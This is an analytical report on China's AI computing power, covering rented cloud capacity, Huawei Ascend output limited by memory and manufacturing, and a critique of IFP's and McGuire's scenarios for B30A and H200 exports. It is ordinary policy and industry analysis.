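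No one outside the cloud companies knows the total amount China rents. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimated it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from reported deals. The upper figure is all the capacity that might be for rent to anyone. King calculated it by taking the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracting sales to China, chips belonging to companies that rent nothing out, and capacity set aside for the leading American laboratories. King thinks the true amount is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate, and ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million is not far above that.

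According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest language models. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use chips abroad for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. Alibaba and ByteDance's use of them suggests that a ChinaTalk reader was right to object that delay should hardly matter for training. The reader thought Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a likelier obstacle.

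Rented chips therefore count toward the computing power Chinese laboratories can use, but not toward what China owns. The baseline "without new imports" can also rise each year, because Chinese companies can rent more Blackwell chips even while the US government refuses to let them buy any.

### The official total

China had 1,590,000 petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to a Chinese government speech that a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The equivalent number of H100s depends on how many bits those operations use for each number.

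Chinese statistics on AI computing power usually refer to 16-bit calculation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which would make the official total about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If the official total referred to 8-bit calculation instead, it would be 800,000 H100-equivalents.

The 16-bit reading is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. That is mildly reassuring, although officials may have missed smuggled chips or counted some that were not yet running. Epoch AI says 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be roughly a third of the Chinese total, which implies a total of about 2 million. The ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates were likely to be similar because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI. Still, about 1.8 million is a reasonable working figure for the end of 2025.

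It is about 11% of the 16 million H100-equivalents that King attributes to the main American cloud companies. Bernstein, an investment research firm, put China's AI computing power in 2025 at 14% of the American level, according to UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production in 2025 differed by a factor of four. McGuire noted that the US Commerce Department expected Chinese companies to make 200,000 AI chips that year. He used 400,000 as his median case for Huawei and 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive one. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast 805,000.

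The high figures turned out to be right. Wallstreetcn's *华为“韬定律”新进展* reported that the market research firm IDC counted 812,000 Huawei AI cards shipped in China in 2025. McGuire's aggressive case was therefore close to an ordinary forecast for that year, except that it assumed all the chips would be 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected about a fifth to be other, mostly weaker, models.

For 2026, Bloomberg's *华为将在中国将其顶级人工智能芯片产量翻倍,而英伟达在中国的地位动摇* reported that Huawei would double production of its top AI chip. The other forecasts, and a figure that people familiar with Huawei's plans gave the Wall Street Journal in 2026, cover all its AI chips:

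| Forecast | Huawei AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, with Chinese-made HBM only | 250,000–300,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | about 1.5 million |
| Epoch AI, median | 1.5 million |

The lowest and highest of these forecasts are less contradictory than they look, because the forecast by Patel and colleagues depends on one type of memory from one country, and Huawei had other memory to use.

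### Why memory sets the limit

A 910C needs two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. Patel and colleagues argued that dies would soon be plentiful. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million of them from TSMC in breach of the export controls, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was expanding. They estimated that SMIC could make millions of Ascend dies with less than half of its most advanced capacity. If dies had been the only constraint, Huawei could have produced more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026.

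Memory was much scarcer. China had acquired about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, most of it before the American controls of December 2024 took full effect. That is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, which use eight stacks each. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out around the end of 2025, after which Huawei would depend on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. They thought CXMT could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, which would be enough for 250,000 chips.

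Epoch AI examined the same constraint in its 2026 study of Huawei's roadmap, and added up the separate sources of memory:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

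Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is almost exactly what Patel and colleagues predicted. The other 1.26 million chips come from a stockpile that lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected, from smuggling, and above all from Huawei's decision to build half of its chips without HBM. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models or large-scale inference.

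Huawei divided the job between two chips that have the same processor. The 950PR only processes the user's input, and its memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes per second, half that of the 910C. The 950DT has much faster memory and can also generate the reply.

Both versions of the 950 also calculate more slowly than the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies, from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400, because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. McGuire read the lower performance as a sign that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips in large numbers.

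So Huawei's computing power grows more slowly than its chip count: from 2025 to 2026, the number of chips rises by 86% and their computing power by about 60%. The mix that Patel and colleagues gave for 2025 is equivalent to about 550,000 H100s, and Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million chips of 2026 into 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents, or 26 times the computing power of Huawei's chips.

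Some evidence suggests that HBM is not the only limit. If the 950PR has no HBM, an HBM shortage cannot explain why Huawei cannot make enough of them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported that production of about 750,000 would fall short of demand, and that SMIC still got far fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC did. According to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, said that China's advanced chip factories could not make enough chips for both phones and AI. Patel and colleagues had expected Huawei to free up capacity by making fewer phone chips.

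It is unclear what type of memory the 950PR uses. Huawei calls it a proprietary form of HBM. Epoch AI inferred from the memory's bandwidth, and from what appears to be a photograph of the chip, that it is closer to ordinary memory. In the photograph, the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. UDN's *傳華為新AI晶片獲青睞 字節跳動、阿里巴巴打算下單* reported that, according to Reuters sources, the chip comes in two versions, one with traditional memory at about 50,000 yuan and one with HBM at about 70,000 yuan. Most likely, the supply of HBM limits production of the chips Huawei most wants to make, and SMIC's capacity limits production of the rest.

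### Evidence from the second half of 2026

In September 2026 Huawei announced that it had deployed more than 1,000 of its large systems and had begun selling Ascend 950 systems in volume. If each deployed system holds 384 chips, like the one Huawei introduced in 2025, together they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. Every estimate of how many 910Cs Huawei has made is well above that, so the figure does not help to choose among the forecasts.

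Supply was tight enough to push up prices. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* reported in September that Huawei had raised the indicated price of its 950DT chip to above 250,000 yuan, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Its sources blamed the cost of high-bandwidth memory, for which Chinese companies were paying several times the normal price. The 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, and the 910C from 90,000 to more than 110,000.

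Epoch AI's study assumed that the 950DT cost $20,000 and found that Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much 4-bit performance per dollar. At the 950DT's price of 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, the B300 offers more than six times as much.

Huawei's expected revenue provides a rough check on its chip volume. Tom's Hardware reported in May that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, based on orders it had already received. At early 2026 prices, 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would bring in almost exactly $12 billion. The orders would therefore cover about 1.2 million chips, but not the 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate, which Huawei did not plan to release until the fourth quarter. Large customers may pay less, in which case $12 billion would buy more chips.

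In October, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, based on Huawei's data, but that supply was still far below domestic demand. According to Huxiu, the record of his remarks included neither a market share nor a method of counting.

The evidence favours a total of 1.2 million to 1.5 million chips for 2026. McGuire's median case was somewhat low and his aggressive case too high. Patel and colleagues expected production to fall without new foreign memory, but it did not. Reaching the upper end of the range depends on the last three months of the year, because 950PR shipments were due to reach full scale only in the second half and the 950DT came even later. A delay of a few weeks would move some of those chips into the 2027 total.

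Huawei's range equals about 720,000 to 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestically produced AI computing power, so all Chinese chipmakers would add roughly 0.9 million to 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That one year's output would be about as much as they had made in all previous years combined.

### The DeepSeek transcript

A leaked document suggests what the shortage may mean for DeepSeek. It is said to be a transcript of a meeting on 20 May 2026 between the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. Gelonghui published the Chinese text with a note that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. In a story in Fortune (2026), Bloomberg said it had not verified the document either, but reported that DeepSeek had paused a new round of fundraising, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments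 to investors. This makes it more likely that the leak came from a real meeting, but it doesn't show that the wording or the numbers are accurate.

OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* cites a transcript in which Liang says that computing power, not talent, is the main gap with the United States. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. To train a very large model, with some 800 billion parameters active at a time, it would need about 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s. Huawei had allocated it 16,000 of the Ascend chips.

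If the numbers are right, DeepSeek's allocation was about 2% of the 750,000 Ascend 950s that Huawei reportedly planned for the year, and the training run would have taken more than a quarter of that total. The ratio of four Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip is plausible because the GB300 is about five times as fast as the 950 at 8-bit computation. Liang did not say what kind of work he was comparing or which version of the 950 he meant.

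The transcript is also relevant to the dispute about what limits production. In UDN's account, Liang called a lack of advanced manufacturing capacity the most serious weakness and did not single out memory. He expected supply constraints to hold Chinese chips back from 2026 to 2028 and to ease in about five years.

DeepSeek's position may since have improved. Inc. Russia reported in September that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. That would be half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, so if the plan is real, the installation will probably take until well into 2027.

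### After the stockpile

Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese HBM, it could produce about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output.

In this forecast, the number of wafers the Chinese memory maker CXMT starts each month for HBM rises from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM shrinks from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But its newer chips do more calculation per gigabyte of memory, and that advantage grows from 2.7 times to 9 times over the same period. Multiplying the two gives a gap in computing power of nearly 200 to one in 2026 and about 100 to one in 2028. Measured by memory bandwidth, the gap in 2028 is only 32 to one.

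Huawei's processors improve slowly because SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so its transistors are about half as dense as TSMC's. Huawei can use larger dies or put more of them in each package, but both cause more defects. It also plans to stack processor layers, but not in an Ascend chip until 2030. Even if China expanded its memory production far beyond current plans, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

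The 1% figure for 2028 is better read as a low case than as a forecast, because it excludes smuggled HBM and chips like the 950PR, which made up half of Huawei's output in 2026. Huawei's roadmap shows no plans for more such chips, but the company could change that if HBM stayed scarce. Huawei has also moved the launch of the Ascend 960DT, which should be twice as fast as the 950, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. The earlier launch helps only to the extent that Huawei can get memory for the chips.

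### What a million chips would add

A million H200s equal a million H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed, but the shipment looks quite different against each baseline:

| Baseline | H100-equivalents | Increase from a million H200s |
|---|---|---|
| All Chinese production in 2026 | about 1 million | about 100% |
| Chips inside China at the end of 2025 | about 1.8 million | about 55% |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad | about 2.8 million | about 35% |

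All three percentages depend on the assumption that China would make just as many chips of its own if it could buy H200s. The counts behind them are also uncertain. ChinaTalk's 90% range for rented and owned chips together would put the 35% anywhere from 21% to 56%.

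## The October 2025 scenarios for selling the B30A

On 25 October 2025, a few days before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping for trade talks, IFP published nine scenarios for the American lead in computing power in 2026, with and without sales of the B30A. For each scenario, IFP divided the computing power American companies would get from chips made in 2026 by the amount Chinese companies would get. The unit is the B300-equivalent, measured by total processing performance, so a B30A counts as half a B300 and an H100 as about a quarter.

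The sale never went ahead, so the export scenarios can't be compared with actual results. But later data are relevant to most of the model's inputs, and IFP adapted the model for its H200 forecast in December.

### American production

IFP counts a chip as American if an American company designed it, wherever it was made. It had no direct count of these chips, so it started from Nvidia's revenue. In the first half of Nvidia's financial year, data-centre chips brought in $68.0 billion of the company's $90.8 billion revenue. IFP applied the same proportion to analysts' forecast for the full year, which gave $154.7 billion. It assumed that 80% of the chips were Blackwells, at an average of about $45,800 each, and the rest were H100s. This gave 2.97 million Blackwells and 743,000 H100s, together equivalent to 2.31 million B300s.

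To get from 2025 to 2026, IFP used the installed stock of Nvidia chips. The stock was 1.02 million B300-equivalents at the end of 2024, and adding the production of 2025 brought it to 3.34 million. IFP assumed that it would then grow 2.3-fold in a year, the average rate that Epoch AI had found since 2019. Nvidia's production in 2026 is the increase:

*3.34 million × 2.3 − 3.34 million ≈ 4.34 million*

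The last step adds the other American chip companies, mainly Google, Amazon and AMD. Nvidia used 63% of TSMC's capacity for the advanced packaging that nearly all these chips need. IFP assumed that the other companies got as much computing power out of each unit of packaging as Nvidia did:

*4.34 million ÷ 0.63 ≈ 6.89 million*

The growth rate is the weakest of these inputs. By IFP's numbers, the Nvidia stock grew 3.3-fold in 2025, so a return to 2.3-fold growth in 2026 would be a sharp slowdown, with annual production rising only 1.9-fold. Epoch AI found in autumn 2026 that the computing power added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If American production grew at that rate, it would reach about 9.2 million B300-equivalents in 2026, a third more than IFP assumed.

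The starting figure for 2025 looks low too. Nvidia's revenue for the year was $215.9 billion, compared with the forecast of $206.6 billion, according to edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, which reproduces part of the company's accounts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* also cites Jensen Huang as saying that Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025, a number IFP's model does not reach until January 2026. The packaging step is better supported, since Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has a little over 60% of all AI computing power.

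### China's own chips, smuggling and the American share

IFP estimated that China would produce 167,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. It averaged two forecasts of Huawei's output, 62,000 from SemiAnalysis and 160,000 from Bloomberg, then multiplied the average by 1.5 because Bernstein estimated that China's other chip companies together made half as much as Huawei.

The forecasts behind the average differ widely. The Chinese total would be 93,000 using the SemiAnalysis forecast alone and 240,000 using Bloomberg's. Evidence from 2026 favours a total of 240,000 or more. If all Chinese chipmakers add 0.9 million to 1.1 million H100-equivalents that year, that is about 240,000 to 290,000 B300s on IFP's scale.

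The smuggling figure is based on an estimate by the Center for a New American Security that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. If these were all H100s, they would have been equivalent to 37,000 B300s, or 4% of American production that year. IFP assumed that smugglers would take the same share in 2026, which would be 276,000 B300-equivalents.

Keeping the smuggled share at 4% makes the smuggled quantity grow more than sevenfold in two years. The 276,000 smuggled in one year would equal between 650,000 and 1 million H100s, depending on the measure. Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025 was 660,000 H100 equivalents. The 4% is therefore a rather high assumption, though Epoch AI's range is wide enough to allow it.

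The last input is how the chips that do not go to China are divided. IFP assigns 75% to the United States and 25% to its partners, and links this split to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Epoch AI's study of more than 500 large systems. The study's summary, as quoted by Human Progress, puts the American share at about 75% of the total, but that total includes China. IFP also takes from the study that the American share is five times the Chinese one, which would put China at about 15%. The United States would then have 75 of the remaining 85 percentage points, or 88%. Using 88% would raise all nine ratios by about 18% in America's favour.

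### The nine results

Six of the nine scenarios involve legal sales and two involve smuggling. For each of these eight, IFP calculated results with both elastic and inelastic supply. When supply is inelastic, chips that go to China proportionally reduce the supply for the United States and its partners. IFP also counts supply as inelastic if Chinese companies buy their own chips instead of renting from American cloud providers, because those providers would then need fewer chips.

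The whole model fits into two formulas, where *P* is planned American production, *s* the share of it that goes to China, and *C* Chinese production:

*elastic: ratio = 0.75 × P ÷ (s × P + C)*

*inelastic: ratio = 0.75 × (1 − s) × P ÷ (s × P + C)*

With no exports and no smuggling, *s* is zero. American companies get 0.75 × 6.89 million, or 5.17 million B300-equivalents, and Chinese companies get only the 167,000 that China makes:

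*5.17 million ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31*

In the scenario that IFP calls conservative, Nvidia sells China chips equal to 26% of its planned output. That is 26% of 4.34 million, or 1.13 million, which is 16% of planned production by all American companies. With elastic supply, the American side stays at 5.17 million:

*5.17 million ÷ (1.13 million + 167,000) ≈ 4.0*

| Scenario | Share of planned US output going to China | B300-equivalents going to China | US lead, elastic supply | US lead, inelastic supply |
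|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports banned, no smuggling | 0 | 0 | 31 to 1 | The same |
| Exports banned, smuggling continues | 4% | 276,000 | 11.7 to 1 | 11.2 to 1 |
| Conservative: 26% of Nvidia's output | 16% | 1.13 million | 4.0 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Baseline: 45% of Nvidia's output | 28% | 1.95 million | 2.4 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Aggressive: 45% of all US companies' output | 45% | 3.10 million | 1.6 to 1 | China leads, 1.1 to 1 |

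All nine ratios follow from the formulas, but IFP's text contains three errors that do not affect them. For the aggressive scenario with elastic supply, it gives 31% as both the share of planned output that China buys and the Chinese share of revenue. If China bought 31% of planned output, the American lead would be 2.2 to 1. The published lead of 1.6 to 1 requires China to buy 45%. The 31% is correct for revenue, because the extra chips bring total sales to 145% of the plan, and 45 out of 145 is 31%. The two smaller errors are in the other elastic export scenarios, where the text puts China's share of Nvidia's revenue at 22% and 35%, but the arithmetic gives 21% and 31%.

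IFP's summary compares a US lead of 31 to 1 under a perfectly enforced ban with one of 4 to 1 under conservative exports, a nearly eightfold drop. Part of that drop comes from smuggling rather than the B30A. If the government bans exports but smuggling continues at the assumed rate, the lead is 11.7 to 1, and approving the B30A then reduces it about threefold. The summary's comparison describes the government's choice only if a ban would also have stopped smuggling, which no earlier ban had done.

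The figures at the two ends of the table were the most widely repeated. *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduced a post warning that the United States could go from a 31-fold lead to a 1.1-fold Chinese lead. With inelastic supply, China would overtake the United States only if it received more than about 41% of all American-designed chips. With elastic supply, it would need chips equal to about 73% of planned American production. Nvidia could supply the 41% alone only by selling China two-thirds of its output. IFP instead assumed that Google and Amazon would sell China their own chips or build large data centres there, although they generally only rent the chips out.

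### Where 26% and 45% come from

The two percentages are assumptions about Chinese demand, not predictions. Calling the 45% case the baseline makes it sound like the expected outcome, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the conservative case.

The 26% is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the US export controls of 2022. It probably covers the whole company, which then sold many chips for video games. An extract on CapEdge from Nvidia's annual report gives 23% for the 2021 financial year, counting billings to China, including Hong Kong, for all products.

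Nvidia's later sales of AI chips are a closer parallel and suggest that China would take a smaller share. According to Epoch AI, China accounted for 19% of Nvidia's data-centre sales while the H800 was legal, and for about 13% of its revenue in 2024, when Nvidia was offering the H20 there. The H800 calculated as fast as the H100, so its buyers' position was fairly similar to that of potential B30A buyers. If China took 19% of Nvidia's output in 2026, the American lead would be 5.2 to 1 with elastic supply, and at 13% it would be 7.1 to 1.

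The cost also makes 26% look high for a conservative case. That would mean about 2.3 million B30As, which would cost $51 billion at the reported price of $22,500 each. The baseline would cost $88 billion. Companies headquartered in China spent $25.0 billion on all Nvidia products in the year to January 2025 and $19.7 billion in the year after, according to edgar.tools. A constant share of Nvidia's output costs much more than it used to because American companies have increased their own spending so fast.

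Past spending is an imperfect guide to demand for the B30A, for two reasons. Chinese companies spent those sums when they could legally import only weakened chips, so their purchases understate what they would pay for better ones. When the H200 became available, they ordered more than 2 million for 2026, equivalent to about 530,000 B300s. That is just under half of the conservative case, even though the H200 offers less performance per dollar than the B30A would have.

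IFP based the 45% on sales by the makers of chipmaking machines, which China had stockpiled with government subsidies as export restrictions tightened. TrendForce reported that in 2024 China accounted for 44% of sales at Tokyo Electron, 42% at Lam Research, 41% at KLA, and 36% at both ASML and Applied Materials. China's share of the five companies' combined sales was nearly 39%, so 45% is slightly above the highest individual share and well above the average. At 39%, the American lead would be 2.8 to 1 with elastic supply, compared with 2.4 to 1 in the baseline.

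The comparison shows that Chinese companies will buy heavily when they expect a supply to be cut off, but it is weaker evidence of how many AI chips they would buy. Chipmaking machines stay useful for many years, and factories producing ordinary chips for cars and appliances need them too. AI chips lose value much faster, so companies have less reason to stockpile them.

Both percentages are shares of actual revenue, but IFP applied them to planned output, which makes its estimate of China's purchases cautious if supply is elastic. In that case Nvidia makes extra chips for China, so a purchase equal to 26% of planned output is only 21% of what Nvidia ends up selling. For China to reach 26% of actual sales, it would have to buy chips equal to 35% of planned output, and the lead would be about 3 to 1.

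None of the nine scenarios covers Washington approving the chip and Chinese companies buying few or none, which was an important possibility at the time. The lead would then be the same as under a ban. IFP expected China's resistance to American chips to fade. thezvi thought it highly unlikely that China would refuse the B30A and pointed to a 9% rise in Nvidia's share price as the prospect of sales grew. That is weak evidence, because the same post lists several partnerships and a $500 billion revenue forecast that Nvidia had announced the day before, which could also explain the rise.

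### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time shows how much each contributes. The right-hand column starts from the conservative scenario with elastic supply.

| Change | US lead with no exports or smuggling | US lead with conservative exports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 to 1 | 4.0 to 1 |
| Chinese production of 93,000 | 56 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 |
| Chinese production of 240,000 | 22 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |
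| US production of 9.2 million | 41 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 |
| US gets 88% of unexported chips | 36 to 1 | 4.7 to 1 |
| Inelastic supply | 31 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| China buys 13% of Nvidia's output | Does not apply | 7.1 to 1 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's output | Does not apply | 2.4 to 1 |

Once exports begin, the share that China buys affects the lead far more than anything else. Varying that share between 13% and 45% changes the lead threefold, while the uncertainty about Chinese production changes it by about a tenth, because the 167,000 chips that China makes are only about 13% of its total in that case.

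Without exports, those chips are China's entire supply, so the ratio depends mostly on how many there are. This makes the 31 to 1 ratio the least certain of the nine results. It is based on two Huawei forecasts, which would have given 22 to 1 and 56 to 1 if IFP had used them separately. Production estimates from 2026 suggest a ratio toward the lower end of that range, unless American production has also exceeded the forecast.

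American production hardly matters under the export scenarios because IFP defines Chinese purchases as a percentage of it. If Nvidia makes a third more chips, China also buys a third more. If exports were instead a fixed number of chips, they would become a smaller part of the total as American production grew.

The ratio is also most sensitive to the first chips that arrive, because China starts from so little. The 276,000 smuggled B300-equivalents alone cut the ratio from 31 to 11.7, while the next 850,000 or so cut it to 4.0. The absolute gap changes much less. With no exports, American companies gain 5.0 million B300-equivalents more than Chinese companies in 2026. With conservative exports and elastic supply, they gain 3.9 million more, so the gap shrinks by 23% while the ratio falls by 87%. The ratio is more useful for judging how closely Chinese companies could match American ones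 in the size of their training runs or the number of users they serve, and the gap for judging how much more computing power American companies would have.

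## Forecasts of unlimited H200 sales

IFP and McGuire published their H200 forecasts in December 2025, before officials had set a limit on sales, so both had to assume how many chips China would buy. IFP estimated how far the American lead in chips made in 2026 would shrink, while McGuire compared the imports with what China could make itself.

### From the B30A to the H200

IFP kept its nine B30A scenarios and most of their inputs, but assumed that China's money would buy less computing power. A training cluster of H200s costs almost 50% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s, so the same spending buys about 70% as much computing power. IFP had assumed that subsidies would cover the extra cost of B30As, but for H200s it allowed subsidies of up to $15 billion in every scenario, which is not enough to cover the extra cost. It also assumed that China would keep smuggling Blackwells,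 since those would still be illegal.

The unit also changed, from total processing performance (TPP) to the B300's 8-bit speed. This alone reduces the American lead with no exports or smuggling from 31:1 to 21:1. Matching a B300 takes five of Huawei's 910Cs by TPP but only 3.3 by 8-bit speed, so China's expected production rises from 167,000 to about 250,000 B300-equivalents for the same number of chips.

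IFP gave three different ranges for the lead under unlimited sales. Its summary gives 6.7 to 1.2. The main text gives 4.0 to 1.3 if American companies are using FP4 at scale, and 6.7 to 2.1 if they exploit it. Those two conditions are nearly the same, so one of them must be a mistake.

Rebuilding the calculation from IFP's inputs shows which. In the conservative scenario, spending that would have bought 1.13 million B300-equivalents buys about 780,000 in the form of H200s. Adding 250,000 from Chinese factories and 276,000 in smuggled Blackwells (IFP's earlier 4% rate) gives

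*5.17 million ÷ (780,000 + 250,000 + 276,000) ≈ 4.0*

With full use of FP4, American production counts 2.4 times as much and the smuggled Blackwells three times as much:

*12.4 million ÷ (780,000 + 250,000 + 830,000) ≈ 6.7*

| Use of FP4 | US lead, no exports or smuggling | US lead, unlimited H200 sales |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 to 1 | 4.0 to 1.3 |
| Full | 49 to 1 | 6.7 to 2.1 |

The 4.0 to 1.3 range therefore applies to American companies not using FP4. The summary's range combines the best case with FP4 and the worst case without it. The same reconstruction gives 1.26 for that worst case, so the difference between 1.2 and 1.3 is probably rounding. The reconstruction matches the published ratios without counting any extra chips bought with the subsidies. If the $15 billion bought more H200s at Nvidia's reported asking price of $27,000 each, the 4.0 would fall to about 3.4.

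As with the B30A, the comparison with a perfectly enforced ban overstates the effect of approval. If sales stayed illegal and smuggling continued at the same rate, the lead would be about 9.8 to 1 without FP4 and 11.5 to 1 with it. Unlimited sales on the conservative scale would reduce that lead by a factor of about 2.5 without FP4 and 1.7 with it. Most of the fall from 49 to 6.7 in the FP4 case comes from smuggled Blackwells, the only chips China has in the model that benefit from FP4.

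IFP did not state its scenarios in numbers of H200s, but they work out to about 2 million in the conservative scenario, 3.4 million in the baseline and the equivalent of 5.4 million in the aggressive one. Phillips-Robins reported that IFP expected more than 2 million.

### McGuire's three million chips

McGuire assumed that Nvidia would export 3 million H200s to China in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. He argued that these numbers were modest because they would be about 9% of the computing power Nvidia produced in 2026 and 3% in 2027, whereas China had provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. He did not derive the export numbers from Chinese budgets or Nvidia's capacity.

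The share falls even though the number of chips rises by half, because he expected Nvidia's chips to improve quickly. The two percentages imply that the average Nvidia chip would have about five times the H200's TPP in 2026 and nearly 15 times in 2027. They depend on his estimate of Nvidia's output, which is about twice IFP's. Using IFP's estimate, 3 million H200s would make up 18% of Nvidia's computing power by TPP and 27% by 8-bit speed.

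The assumption looks much less modest in dollars. At $27,000 each, 3 million H200s would cost $81 billion. TheStreet Pro's *New Nvidia Price Target After Trump Serves 20 Billion Boost* gave $315 billion as a realistic estimate of Nvidia's sales for the following year. If the $81 billion were added to that, China would provide about a fifth of the total, roughly its share before the controls. An H200 offers less computing power per dollar than a Blackwell, so China's share of the computing power would be much smaller than its share of the revenue.

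McGuire's most quoted claim is that China would acquire more computing power in 2026 than it could otherwise make in any year before 2028 or 2029. He used his high case for Huawei, and readers can reproduce his calculation using the chips' TPP. A 910C is equivalent to 0.76 of an H200, according to the figures in *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. Huawei's Ascend 950, with a TPP of about 8,000, is equivalent to half an H200.

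| Year | Huawei's production, high case | In H200-equivalents | Imported H200s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 million 910Cs, 1 million 950s | 1.3 million | 3 million | 4.3 million |
| 2027 | 4 million 950s | 2.0 million | 4.5 million | 6.5 million |

Huawei's projected 2027 output, equal to 2.0 million H200s, is less than half of the 4.3 million that China would have acquired in 2026. McGuire gave no production figure for 2028, when the Ascend 960 should be widely available. The 960 is about twice as fast as the 950, so 4 million of them would equal about 4.0 million H200s, just short of the 2026 total. China would therefore match that total in 2028 if Huawei could make slightly more than 4 million, and otherwise in 2029.

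China would need to import about 760,000 H200s to lift its 2026 total above Huawei's production in 2027. To lift it above 4 million Ascend 960s in 2028, China would need about 2.8 million H200s, nearly as many as McGuire assumed. The claim that imports would put China ahead of its own 2027 output is therefore quite robust, but the version that mentions 2029 is not.

McGuire also described the imports as a boost of at least two to three years. That is true of the annual rate, but the lead is shorter when measured by the accumulated total. In his high case, and again assuming 4 million Ascend 960s in 2028, Huawei alone would take until about the end of March 2028 to supply the computing power China would have acquired during 2026 with the H200s, a lead of about 15 months. With his median figures, which are half as large, the lead would be two years.

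He illustrated the scale by dividing the 3 million chips equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Each would get 750,000, and a company that put all of its chips in one place would have a data centre nearly three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus, the largest then operating. Its servers alone would draw up to 960 megawatts, based on IFP's figure for an H200 server.

### Orders, stock and price

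According to the Reuters report that BNN Bloomberg carried three weeks after the approval, most of the 2 million or more H200s on order were for China's large internet companies. The total is close to the one in IFP's conservative scenario and two-thirds of what McGuire assumed.

Nvidia had 700,000 H200s in stock, about 100,000 of them in a version that joins the chip to an Nvidia processor. To fill the orders, it needed TSMC to make another 1.3 million, starting in the second quarter. McGuire's figure of 3 million would have required 2.3 million new chips in the rest of the year. IFP estimates that Nvidia made about 2.5 million H100s and H200s in all of 2024, when they were its main product. By 2026, Nvidia was using the same suppliers for Blackwell chips and preparing their successor, Rubin.

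Nvidia said that licensed sales to China would have no effect on its ability to supply American customers. This is plausible for chips already in stock, but less so for new ones. An H200 needs six stacks of memory, and a B300 needs eight of the same type. If memory limits production, each new H200 uses memory that could have gone into three-quarters of a B300, which has 1.9 times the H200's 8-bit speed. IFP recognised that such a shift would reduce the world's total computing power, but in its results for inelastic supply it seems to assume that America loses only as much computing power as China gains, so it probably understates the American loss.

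Chinese companies had good reason to order at Nvidia's asking price of around $27,000 per chip. A module of eight was expected to cost about 1.5 million yuan, 25% more than the 1.2 million yuan H20 module, for roughly six times the performance. Grey-market sellers wanted more than 1.75 million yuan for an equivalent module. Nvidia's price also supports IFP's 70% assumption, because an H200 at $27,000 provides 66% to 73% as much 8-bit speed per dollar as a B30A at its reported price of $22,500.

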